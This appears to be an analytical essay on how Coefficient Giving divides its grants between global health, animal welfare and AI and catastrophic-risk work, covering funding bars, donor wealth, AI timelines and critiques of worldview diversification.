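Since the 2018 framework, each portfolio has had its own funding bar. The bar and the supply of grants above it determine how much money the portfolio can use.

Coefficient Giving measures grants in its global health and wellbeing portfolio against the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which counts as 1x. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so a dollar for someone who earns $500 a year is worth $50,000 ÷ $500 = 100x. To convert health into the same unit, it values a year of healthy life at $100,000. A programme that adds a healthy year for $50 therefore scores $100,000 ÷ $50 = 2,000x.

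In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved this bar to about 1,000x and raised GiveWell's allocation for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It calculated that the new bar equaled about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell had just lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x, so GiveWell's next grant would still do about 1.3 times as much good per dollar (6 ÷ 4.5) as the weakest grant Coefficient Giving would now make. Moving money to GiveWell was the obvious way to close that gap.

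Halving the bar came with more than five times as much money for GiveWell because so many of its possible grants have similar value. Three years earlier, Open Philanthropy had roughly doubled the health bar after its available assets fell, as Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, and had cut GiveWell's funding from $350 million to $100 million a year.

Berger thought grants for catastrophic risks were more spread out. Some were far above the bar and others far below it, so a small change in the bar would affect fewer of them. An invented example shows how this can change a portfolio's share:

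| | Health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Grants available above the old bar | $100 million | $400 million |
| Extra grants available if the bar is halved | $900 million | $100 million |
| Total at the new bar | $1,000 million | $500 million |

At the old bars, catastrophic risks get 80% of the money. When the funder becomes richer and halves both bars, catastrophic risks get 33%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI or the worldview behind the grants. AI's share therefore tends to rise when the donors have less money and fall when they have more.

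This fits what happened to GiveWell's funding, but it does not explain why AI grants grew so much. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for catastrophic risk grants, and in its 2023 review it decided to keep the higher bar. Berger did not give a figure for the bar, but he estimated that the supply of grants above it had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate, funding for AI and biosecurity would have grown from $198 million in 2024 to about $445 million in 2026, but the actual 2026 figure will be more than $1.1 billion.

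### The donors' wealth and the money still to come

Good Ventures' assets available for giving fell by roughly half over 2022, largely because of a drop in Meta's share price. They later recovered about half of the loss, then grew by roughly another 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. The donors had also long wanted to spend faster, and as staff came to expect more money, they deferred more to the donors.

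Some of that money may come from people who became rich through AI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Coefficient Giving wants grantees to expand now so they can use such gifts well later. It also thinks a health funder does more good by spreading money evenly over time than by saving it for a year when many other donors are giving. Good Ventures can spend early because its money is easier to access, while people whose wealth is in a private or newly listed company may have to wait.

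The amount is very uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes it as the product of three unknowns: what the assets will be worth, how much of them will go to philanthropy soon, and how much of that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each turned out to be half as large as expected, only an eighth of the expected money would arrive. Coefficient Giving thinks the money is as likely to be much more than expected as it is to be little or nothing.

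Open Philanthropy had made a similar forecasting mistake before, when it expected the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange's founder, to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed, staff cut their estimate of future funding for the field by more than half. Where they have no clear data, they assume that the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to a field's total funding, so halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. This increase in value was one of their main reasons for moving money towards AI and biosecurity in 2023.

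The same rule has the opposite result if new donors arrive. If they double the money available for AI safety, Coefficient Giving's next dollar there will do half as much good, and the case for spending it on health or animals will be stronger. People who made their money at AI companies may well prefer AI causes, so Coefficient Giving could give AI a smaller share of its own money while the field receives far more in total.

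A fall in AI share prices would affect some causes more than others. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. Another commenter suggested that the loss might matter less for AI safety, because slower progress would also make the work less urgent.

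The Against Malaria Foundation now depends at least partly on AI companies too, although malaria would be just as urgent after a crash. The charity announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had promised it future shares from those investments. If the shares do well, money from an AI boom will pay for bed nets.

Outside donors also limit what the staff can decide. They supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and around a fifth in 2025. Many want to support a particular cause, and Berger wrote that treating their gifts as interchangeable would do them a disservice. A donor who gives only to fight lead poisoning lowers AI's share of the total even if all the staff would have preferred an AI grant.

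### Shorter timelines and too few grantmakers

Staff have come to expect transformative AI sooner, which is a reason to give more to AI safety straight away. If the most important years are close, a grant made in 2035 may be too late. Berger also came to expect AI to change the world more than he had once thought, and by early 2024 he considered AI safety work more important for that reason.

Short AI timelines are also a reason to spend global health money sooner. Coefficient Giving argued in July 2026 that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that far fewer people would need health aid later. A fixed sum for global health would then do more good now than in 20 years. So the same forecast supports faster giving in both portfolios and affects AI's share only if the case for speed is stronger in one of them.

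For several years Open Philanthropy had too few people to spend more on AI. Its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff working on them only doubled. After the 2023 review, another reader estimated that Open Philanthropy was spending at most $150 million a year on AI risk, less than 1% of the donors' wealth, and called this far too conservative. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the main reason was a lack of staff and asked readers to encourage people to apply.

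Berger later judged that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024, partly because it had failed to hire a senior outsider to run the programme. It had also been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and was slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more useful.

GiveWell's recommendations need far less of Coefficient Giving's staff time, because it can transfer a very large sum to GiveWell, whose own researchers find the grants. Many of those grants pay to deliver health programmes, which can grow more easily than a research group or a policy campaign. When the donors want to spend much more within a few months, these are strong practical reasons to send a lot of the extra money to GiveWell, whatever anyone thinks of the worldview behind its recommendations.

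The AI staff have tried to overcome the same limit on staff time by making larger grants with fewer approvals. They gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. But Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main obstacle to having more impact.

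The speed of the change suggests that such practical matters count for a lot. In March 2026, Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up new organisations that could grow later. Six months later, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving attributed the growth to shorter AI timelines, the prospect of new donors and the number of good opportunities its staff were finding. It had not announced any change in how credible it found each worldview.

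### How much the worldviews explain

The clearest evidence comes from the last formal review of the split, which staff began in late 2022 to work out what to recommend to Tuna and Moskovitz. They concluded that more of the upcoming funding should go to catastrophic risks. Berger attributed this to the fall in assets, the end of the FTX fund and the progress of AI. He did not mention greater confidence in longtermism or a new view of what people owe to future generations.

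These reasons fit the 2018 framework, which allowed for giving a worldview more money when its opportunities were unusually good, but a funder that didn't think in terms of worldviews could have used nearly all of them too. The review's main target was also a poor guide to later spending. Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its giving for catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. AI and biosecurity commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone, and are on course to almost triple in 2026.

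The framework explains more about the cuts Open Philanthropy did not make. When money was short in 2023, a funder that judged everything by its effect on the long-run future could have stopped paying for malaria nets. Open Philanthropy instead kept GiveWell's funding at $100 million a year and planned to maintain or increase its own health and animal programmes. In lean years, GiveWell's share has stayed close to the 10% minimum, and Coefficient Giving linked the share to that minimum in December 2025. It expected the $175 million it had then planned for GiveWell in 2026 to be a little over 10% of its giving, and recalled that in 2018 it had described GiveWell as representing straightforward charity.

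The two people who made the case for the GiveWell grants disagreed even about this connection. Berger thought that supporting safer, better-tested programmes alongside riskier ones had some extra value as worldview diversification, though in July 2026 he called that value modest. Reid thought that comparing the funding bars already accounted for everything that mattered. Both supported the same $1 billion, so the decision did not depend on who was right.

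The worldviews therefore seem to explain why there are separate portfolios and why none of them falls to zero. Whether AI gets 25% or 40% in a particular year depends more on the donors' wealth, the available grants and the number of people who can assess them than on the worldviews. Coefficient Giving has not published the credence it gives each worldview, so outsiders can't check whether the shares match those credences.

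The next change may favour health. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion for GiveWell a one-off surge, but in November Reid announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. If half of the malaria money is for 2027, GiveWell's recommendations will receive $2.5 billion that year, and AI grants would have to grow to about two and a half times their 2026 level to keep pace. Berger wrote in 2024 that he expected to revisit the division between portfolios before the end of 2026. Whatever the outcome, Coefficient Giving has already promised GiveWell's recommendations $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028.

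## Whether AI risk needs a worldview of its own

Coefficient Giving keeps its AI grants apart from its health grants because it assumes they rest on different worldviews. Yet anyone who hopes to be alive in 20 years has a reason to want AI to go well, whatever they think about future generations. If an AI catastrophe is fairly likely within a few decades, and money can make it less likely, funding AI safety might do more good than buying malaria nets, even for a donor who cares only about people alive today. The choice between the two portfolios would then depend more on facts than on values.

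Open Philanthropy accepted this possibility in 2018, when Karnofsky wrote that a large enough cut in catastrophic risk could be worth paying for because of its benefits to the current generation alone. This was also part of why he wanted a separate bucket for straightforward charity. A near-termist who counts only humans might still choose unconventional grants, perhaps including some work on catastrophic risks, so he did not rely on that worldview to keep money going to people in need.

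### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the argument to the US government. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade.
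2. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, this saves about 180,000 American lives.
4. US agencies value a life saved at $7 million or more. Even at $7 million, and with a heavy discount because the benefits come later, the package is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

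The package passes the government's test without counting future people or foreigners. But a health charity has to pass a much harder test. Worldwide, cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is 16 times what well-studied health programmes spend to save a life.

The calculation also provides little information about AI in particular. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. They call their AI estimates more speculative than those for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, because both of these already existed when they wrote and human-level AI did not.

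### Estimates on either side of the funding bar

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims more broadly that nobody needs longtermism to treat existential risk as a top priority. Thornley disagreed in a comment. On the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, reducing existential risk saves one person alive today for about $9,000, and the same money would save about two people from malaria. He concluded that if future people don't matter, donors should choose global health or animal welfare.

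Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong. Suppose AI safety needed its own Manhattan Project, costing $26 billion in today's money, to lower the risk by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, at $325 each.

Coefficient Giving's health bar of $100 per year of healthy life gives us a way to compare these figures. If the average person alive has about 40 years left, the estimates come out as follows:

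| Assumption | Cost per present life saved | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Thornley's more optimistic figure | $9,000 | $225 |
| $26 billion lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by 1 point | $325 | $8 |

The three rows cover the same people, valued in the same way, but the cost per life is about 250 times as high in the first row as in the last. The gap comes mostly from different guesses about how much spending reduces the risk. Thornley conceded that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence about this.

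Thornley's figure is also an average over a mixed package. He and Shulman think a 0.5-point reduction is a better estimate of what the whole package would achieve. If the $10 billion for AI produced about a tenth of that reduction, it would meet the health bar, so AI work might pass even though the package as a whole fails. Nobody has shown that it would produce that much, but the assumption is not extravagant.

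Even if the first AI grants meet the health bar when only people alive today are counted, later ones may not. Suppose the last grant in one year costs $60 for each year of life it saves among people alive today. If funding for the field then triples, and the good done by the next dollar falls in proportion, the last grant will cost $180 per year of life. It would fail the health bar unless the danger had grown or future generations were also counted. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have roughly tripled in a year, so longtermism could make little difference to whether it funds AI safety but a large difference to whether it spends $300 million or $1 billion.

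A near-termist can still give future people some weight. Under one version of the view that Karnofsky described in 2018, future people count up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the present population. With a cap of ten times, Thornley's $9,000 falls to about $900 per life counted, well below the cost of saving a life through health programmes. The lower figure applies only if the near-termist thinks that people lose something by never being born, which many deny.

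### Which catastrophes to prevent

Values also affect the choice between grants within the AI and biosecurity portfolio. One grant might lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, while another might lower the chance of a disaster killing a billion people by 1 in 10,000. The first would save 80,000 present lives in expectation and the second 100,000. Someone who counts only present people should choose the second. A longtermist would probably choose the first, because humanity could recover from losing a billion people but not from extinction. In the comments on the Forum post, its writer credits Max Nadeau with a similar point about how Open Philanthropy prioritizes between extinction and lesser catastrophes.

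Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save very few people alive today, so they are valuable mainly for the generations that might follow. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should build them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay, because a policy that put future generations first would demand sacrifices that voters would reject. Private donors don't need voters' consent, so they can fund more refuges if they value them.

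The argument from present lives also leaves out animals. Another commenter on the Forum post noted that some people expect the near future to contain more suffering than happiness, mainly because of farmed and wild animals. These people would see extinction as a loss only if they had hope for the distant future. A near-termist who gives weight to animals may therefore reject AI grants that a near-termist focused on humans would accept, even if the two agree on every forecast.

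### Rejecting the method

A near-termist can also object to the way the estimates are made. In 2018 Karnofsky wrote that one reason to be a near-termist is suspicion of radical conclusions drawn from speculation. A funder who counts only present lives doesn't have to speculate about the year 3000, but still has to guess the chance of a catastrophe and how much a grant would change that chance.

Karnofsky's other version of near-termism counts good that someone could observe, in principle, within about 50 years. AI grants fit the time limit. Whether their good counts as observable depends on how loosely we read "in principle", since people would notice a catastrophe but can't directly see one that a grant prevented.

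Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours supports the idea that method matters here at least as much as values. She said that near-termist staff did care about future people. They funded Target Malaria, for example, partly because eradicating malaria would spare people not yet born. But they might doubt that anyone could reduce existential risk, or dislike work with poor feedback. She described them as trying to be "the best utilitarian economists they can be", and the longtermists as trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers.

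Open Philanthropy's definition of a worldview includes beliefs about method, so this difference could justify a separate bucket, but it is a difference of degree. Explaining the division in 2021, Open Philanthropy said that the health and wellbeing team gave more weight to evidence and track records but also supported a good deal of policy and research work with a low chance of success. A team that accepts rough guesses about a housing campaign can't reject an AI grant merely because the estimate behind it is a guess. It would have to show that guesses about AI are much worse.

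Some of the evidence about AI risk is arriving sooner than expected. In 2021 Karnofsky thought it would take decades or more for some key premises of the longtermist work to become very clear, while health and wellbeing grants would more often have recognisable results within about ten years. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, people will soon learn whether such systems are dangerous, but it will still be hard to work out what any one grant contributed.

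### From longtermism to global catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy has gradually stopped using names that refer to the distant future. In 2021 it replaced "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the old name wrongly suggested that the team did not value future generations. The other portfolio was still "Longtermism" in Berger's May 2023 annual review and became "Global Catastrophic Risks" later that year. Berger explained in March 2024 that AI and biological risks "aren’t only 'long-term' issues", because both could threaten many lives in the near future.

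Zabel (2023) had already made a fuller case for the change of emphasis in *EA and Longtermism*, which she wrote in a personal capacity while leading Open Philanthropy's work on building the longtermist community. She argued that people who believe existential risks are large and close don't need effective altruism or longtermism to want to prevent them, since they and their families might die. Ten years earlier the risks had seemed more remote, so the philosophy had mattered more. She worried that leading with it put off capable people who found it too abstract.

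Zabel was writing about recruitment, and her argument works better for that purpose than for setting a budget. Fear for one's family is a good reason to take a job in AI safety, but a funder can't use it to judge whether the next million dollars would save more people through AI safety or through vaccines. Zabel also acknowledged that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism.

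In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, a post in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noticed the same shift at several organisations, including Open Philanthropy, and mildly opposed it. Barnes argued that if work on catastrophic risks is worthwhile only on longtermist grounds, and longtermism is false, impartial donors should move their money to people alive now, but donors who never heard the longtermist argument would not know to do so. Barnes added that changing the label only for marketing, with the same motives as before, "feels somewhat deceptive".

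Berger's reason was a belief about the danger, not just marketing. But his explanation doesn't settle how much of the budget would remain if staff stopped counting future generations. Coefficient Giving's current definition of the worldview doesn't settle this either, because it covers both events that could cause extraordinary harm and events that could "permanently curtail humanity’s potential". A donor can support the portfolio for either reason, and the two reasons may justify different amounts of funding.

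The AI programme also changed its name, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025). Some people had taken the old name to mean that the organisation opposed AI in general. Under the new name, most grants would still aim to prevent catastrophes and would be chosen in the same way. But staff also wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits, such as better health and faster science, which are the goals of other portfolios.

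### One forecast in every portfolio

AI forecasts now influence health giving too. Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell's recommendations more money in July 2026, mainly because it expected new funding and secondarily because it believed AI could reduce the future need for health aid.

Suppose a funder can spend a health dollar today or invest it for 15 years, by which time it will be worth $1.50. If transformative AI has arrived and gone well by then, each dollar will do only a fifth as much good as it does today. Otherwise it will do the same amount. With a 10% chance of such a transformation, waiting does

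1.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.38

times as much good as spending now. With a 60% chance, it does only 0.78 times as much. The funder should wait in the first case and spend in the second, although its values are the same in both.

An AI catastrophe would also reduce the value of health grants. A programme that saves an infant might add 60 years of life. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the expected gain falls to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 years. Health programmes therefore look slightly worse as AI risk rises, while grants that could reduce the risk look better.

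The forecast matters for animal welfare partly because Coefficient Giving is also growing its farm animal budget in expectation of new donors, many of them perhaps enriched by AI. Splitting money among worldviews protects a funder much less against being wrong about AI than against being wrong about whether hens matter. If progress stalled and AI companies lost most of their value, the new donors might never appear, and Coefficient Giving would have expanded all three kinds of work too quickly. The mistake would do less harm in some areas than in others, since saving a child from malaria in 2026 does good whatever happens to AI.

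Coefficient Giving hedges against errors in the forecast mainly within its AI portfolio. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others spread their work across different possible dates. Outside that portfolio, staff can also agree on a grant even when they disagree about the date. Berger and Reid, for example, have different AI timelines, but both supported the extra money for GiveWell.

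Separate portfolios are still useful when one forecast affects them all. With a single portfolio and a single bar, health programmes would compete for money with AI grants that cost $8 or $2,000 per year of life, depending on whose guess staff believed. If staff switched from one guess to the other, malaria funding could rise or fall by hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Separate budgets limit these swings, and a funder can want that protection without believing that AI safety and malaria nets serve different values. But the protection becomes less useful as estimates for AI improve. If staff could estimate with reasonable confidence how much an AI grant helps people alive today, they would have little reason not to compare it with bed nets.

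## Objections to the split, from animal welfare to consistency

Separate budgets stop a funder from shifting abruptly between causes, but they can also keep money in one cause when it would do more good in another. Sempere's objection to the split is based on this problem, and it is hard to dismiss because people can see the problem without comparing an AI grant with a bed net.

### Missed trades between years

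Suppose a funder has $100 in each of two years and always gives half to AI safety and half to health. In the first year, a dollar does 3 units of good in AI safety and 1 in health. In the second year, these figures are reversed. Over the two years, each cause gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 units of good by its own standards. If the funder had instead given the whole $100 to AI safety in the first year and to health in the second, each would have got 100 × 3 = 300.

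A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and hurts nobody. Coefficient Giving can't reply that its worldviews lack a common scale, because the objection only requires comparing each worldview's opportunities in one year with that same worldview's opportunities in another.

Sempere also infers a funder's values from its choices. In the first year of the example, the funder spends money on health that could have bought three times as many units of good in AI safety, which implies that it values a unit of health at least three times as much as a unit of AI safety. In the second year, its choices imply that a unit of health is worth at most a third of a unit of AI safety, so no consistent set of values fits both years.

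He criticizes a simple scheme with fixed yearly budgets, and grants that Open Philanthropy's was probably more sophisticated. In the 2018 framework, each bucket held capital that staff could save for later. Saving captures half of the gain in the example. Health can keep its first $50 and do 300 units of good in the second year, but AI safety can't spend money in the first year that it will only receive in the second. AI safety stays at 200 units unless it borrows health's $50 and repays it a year later. Karnofsky's deals between worldviews could include such a loan. The shares that Coefficient Giving has promised the Against Malaria Foundation look a little like one, whether or not by design, since money goes into AI and biosecurity companies now and any proceeds pay for bed nets later.

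Trading produces smaller gains when returns diminish. Suppose the good done in a year rises with the square root of the money spent, and that $50 still does as much good as before. The best trade gives AI safety $90 in the first year and $10 in the second, and gives health the rest. Each side ends up with about 224 units instead of 200, a gain of 12% rather than 50%.

The trade also depends on forecasting which year will be the good one for AI safety. If it turns out to be the second, the trade leaves each side with about 134 units, so it is worth making only if the forecast is right at least about three times in four, though a smaller trade would need less accuracy. Coefficient Giving can't count on forecasting that well, since in March 2026 it didn't foresee how fast its own AI giving would grow that year.

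Sempere accepts that nobody can yet make all the estimates his argument needs. He considers them fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. He proposes paying to improve them, which he estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. He considers trading between buckets a hack because the terms would depend on how hard each side bargained. He would prefer that the funder decide how much it values each outcome.

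That assumes the funder has one settled set of values. A person torn between worldviews may not, and separate buckets could fairly represent how such a person thinks. But even that person has no reason to refuse a trade that is better according to every worldview they are torn between. The objection shows that fixed yearly shares are a mistake, but not that a funder should merge its buckets. Coefficient Giving's actual shares have changed a great deal from year to year.

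### Why animals don't get most of the near-termist money

In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023), Simnegar accepts Open Philanthropy's division between long-term and near-term giving but asks why animals received so little of the near-term part. By Simnegar's count, they received an average of 17% of it each year.

The argument relies on research that Open Philanthropy helped fund. In 2021 it gave Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study moral weights, partly to help set its own priorities across causes. Rethink Priorities estimated each species' welfare range, roughly the gap between the best and worst it can feel, as a fraction of a human's. The median estimate for a chicken was about 0.33, with a range from 0.002 to 0.87. On the median estimate, cage-free campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities.

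With a gap that large, a donor can reject several of Rethink's assumptions and still favour the hens:

| Change to the assumptions | Advantage of the campaigns |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| The next campaign is a tenth as good as the average | 100 times |
| Pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters in a human life | 10 times |
| Human welfare counts 100 times as much because it is human | 10 times |
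| Pleasure and pain are 1%, and human welfare counts 10 times as much | None |

Each row after the first starts again from 1,000. Simnegar finds the views in the lower rows hard to defend. In one study, patients with chronic muscle and joint pain would have accepted a one-in-five chance of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure, which suggests that pain is much more than 1% of what matters to them. On species, Simnegar argues that if we learned that Danes descend from a different hominid, we would not conclude that they mattered only a thousandth as much as other people.

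Simnegar also draws on Open Philanthropy's AI spending. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, most of its longtermist money went to AI risk, although many thoughtful people doubted that AI was the main danger. If controversy didn't rule out giving AI most of the longtermist money, Simnegar argues, it can't rule out giving animals most of the near-termist money. One possible reply is that the dispute about AI is largely factual, so a funder can average over the competing views, while the dispute about hens is partly moral. But this doesn't help a funder whose main doubt is whether hens feel much, since that is also a factual question.

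Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's health and wellbeing grantmaking, gave several reasons why it estimated the gap to be within a factor of ten. Its grantees had already won many of the easiest campaigns, so the next grant would do about a fifth as much good as the average in the study behind the 1,000-fold estimate. Open Philanthropy also assumed a narrower welfare range and used lower moral weights, based partly on Muehlhauser's work. She pointed out that the larger figure implied moving a hen out of the old conditions for 0.85 years would be worth as much as a year of human life.

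The first reason, evidence about campaigns, reduces the gap from 1,000 to 200. The remaining factor of at least 20 must come mostly from judgements about how much a chicken can feel and how much that matters. Oehlsen was wary of publishing those figures because Open Philanthropy was so unsure of them.

Even a gap of less than tenfold is awkward for a funder that gives people about five times as much as animals. Oehlsen said the gap was within the margin of error, but the error could go either way. If the best estimate is that the next animal grant does 5 times as much good as the next human grant, and that estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the animal grant does between half and 50 times as much good. That uncertainty is no reason to favour the human grant. Oehlsen's other answer, that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should try to equalise returns between people and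 animals at all, did support the existing split. In effect, it defended the animals' share by appealing to worldview diversification, which doesn't explain why the share should be 17% rather than 40%.

Carl Shulman criticised Rethink's method in the comments. He thought it had largely built in its conclusion by measuring every animal against a fixed human value, the choice of unit that causes the two-envelopes problem. His example was a fruit fly and an elephant. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 99% chance they matter equally and a 1% chance that welfare grows with brain activity, so that the elephant matters a million times as much. The elephant is then worth about 10,000 flies on average if we fix the fly's value, but a fly is worth 99% of an elephant if we fix the elephant's.

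Rethink's researchers replied that bigger brains could also mean weaker feelings, since a clever animal has other ways to avoid danger and may not need intense pain. They wanted a method that kept an unlikely theory from determining the result just because it claimed the largest difference between species. A researcher from the project adds in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* that the figures are moral weights only for people who accept certain moral assumptions, and that people who think pleasure and pain are only one part of welfare should start from the figures and adjust them.

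Shulman still preferred funding more animal work to Open Philanthropy's other near-termist grants, because so few donors fund it. So the case for moving some money to animals doesn't depend on the figure of 1,000.

One problem with giving animal welfare a majority is a shortage of projects to fund. *The $120 Million Question* estimates that the four largest funds for effective animal advocacy could absorb about $120 million of new money in the coming year. GiveWell's allocation for 2026 was more than eight times that. Simnegar proposed increasing the funding over several years for this reason, and suggested that very large new projects might still do more good than the human alternatives if they were a tenth as good as the chicken campaigns. Other donors may also fund the available projects first. Bollard (2026), in *The AI Windfall*, reports that people newly rich from AI had already given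 tens of millions of dollars to help farmed animals that year. For now, the argument gives Coefficient Giving a strong reason to expand its animal programme as fast as it can find good grants, and a weaker reason to aim for any particular percentage.

### Whether these are the right worldviews

Simnegar wants Open Philanthropy to follow its near-termist worldviews to their conclusion. In 2024 the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that it should replace those worldviews. He liked worldview diversification but didn't think Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews justified giving so much to global health.

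Health charities seemed to depend on the human-centric, near-termist worldview, and so on two beliefs: that we should care only about those who already exist, and that human welfare matters far more simply because it is human. Chappell did not find either belief a serious candidate. A near-termist who drops the second one may have to put huge numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people, which is hardly the common sense that most supporters of bed nets have in mind. He proposed three different buckets:

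- Pure suffering reduction, which includes animal welfare.
- Reliable growth in what humanity can do, which includes global health and development.
- High-impact long shots, which include AI risk.

A funder would choose among long shots, health and reducing suffering based on how much it trusts its own expected value estimates, and how it weighs the full benefits of a healthier human life, including what that person goes on to do for others, against relieving suffering. A funder that trusts its estimates will favour long shots. One that doesn't will favour health, or reducing suffering if it also doubts that saving people has large indirect benefits. The division would no longer depend on species, so pain relief for human fetuses, for example, would compete for funding with better conditions for hens, not with vaccines.

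This list fits the AI grants better than the old one, since much of the disagreement about them is over whether to trust a rough estimate. But trust is a matter of degree, so a funder would have to decide where one bucket ends and the next begins. Chappell himself put pandemic preparedness somewhere between health and AI.

He described the change as radical in theory but conservative in practice. Several readers disputed that it was conservative. A funder that really wanted to increase humanity's capacity might put more into schools or higher birth rates, and might stop aiming at the very poorest. It might even prefer to save lives in rich countries, where workers produce more. GiveWell's values, by contrast, depend on a person's age but not on where the person lives.

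Chappell welcomed more money for education. He thought the higher cost of saving a life in a rich country would usually outweigh the resident's higher output. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, the rich country's resident would have to contribute 200 times as much to make up for the difference in cost. He also warned against ranking individuals by how productive they are, because people would do it badly and it would encourage prejudice.

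The more serious problem is that most people who pay for bed nets do so because a child's life matters, whatever the child goes on to produce. One reader thought it would be dishonest for Open Philanthropy to adopt a justification that wasn't its real reason. Chappell replied that he wanted Open Philanthropy to change its real reason. If it did, global health's share of funding would depend on indirect effects that GiveWell barely tries to measure, and Chappell wasn't sure anyone could find a good way to measure them.

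Coefficient Giving's 2025 list partly addresses this, because its health and science worldviews differ mainly in method, but it keeps a separate worldview for animals. The organization explains that someone who counts human and animal suffering equally may, in other people's eyes, miss what is distinctively bad about human suffering. Chappell thinks the view that human suffering is distinctively bad is too weak to deserve a bucket, and rearranging the list won't settle that disagreement.

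### Too much for AI

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects to the size of AI's share. By its count, based on a public database of grants, nearly $490 million (58%) of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

Coefficient Giving's own totals imply about 42% for AI and biosecurity. Part of the difference may be that public lists of grants tend to leave out money from other donors. The balance has also shifted since 2025. For 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, about as much as it expected to commit to AI safety. It promised them another $3.5 billion a week after the article appeared.

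The complaint doesn't depend on those percentages, however. Before 2026, Coefficient Giving gave a little over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell estimates that this money saved more than 100,000 lives, or about one for every $10,000, and had other benefits. At that rate, the $351 million committed to AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 35,000 people, most of them small children. To do as much for people alive today, the AI grants would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 4 in a million (35,000 ÷ 8 billion). Many people would find it easy to believe that such a large sum could do this, but no trial supports it.

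Jacobin goes further and argues that AI safety fails Coefficient Giving's tests for choosing causes. It says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and is no longer neglected, because Anthropic went public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

The second point depends on counting spending on AI as spending on AI safety. Investors value Anthropic for the AI it sells, and money that makes AI more powerful can make safety work more necessary. A better test is how much the companies and other donors spend on safety itself, and whether they would fund the projects that Coefficient Giving supports. The point about tractability is more serious, because Coefficient Giving still cannot point to a measured reduction in the danger. A grant can still be useful without a complete plan, as vaccine research was before anyone had a vaccine, and Berger thinks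 better AI systems have made safety research easier.

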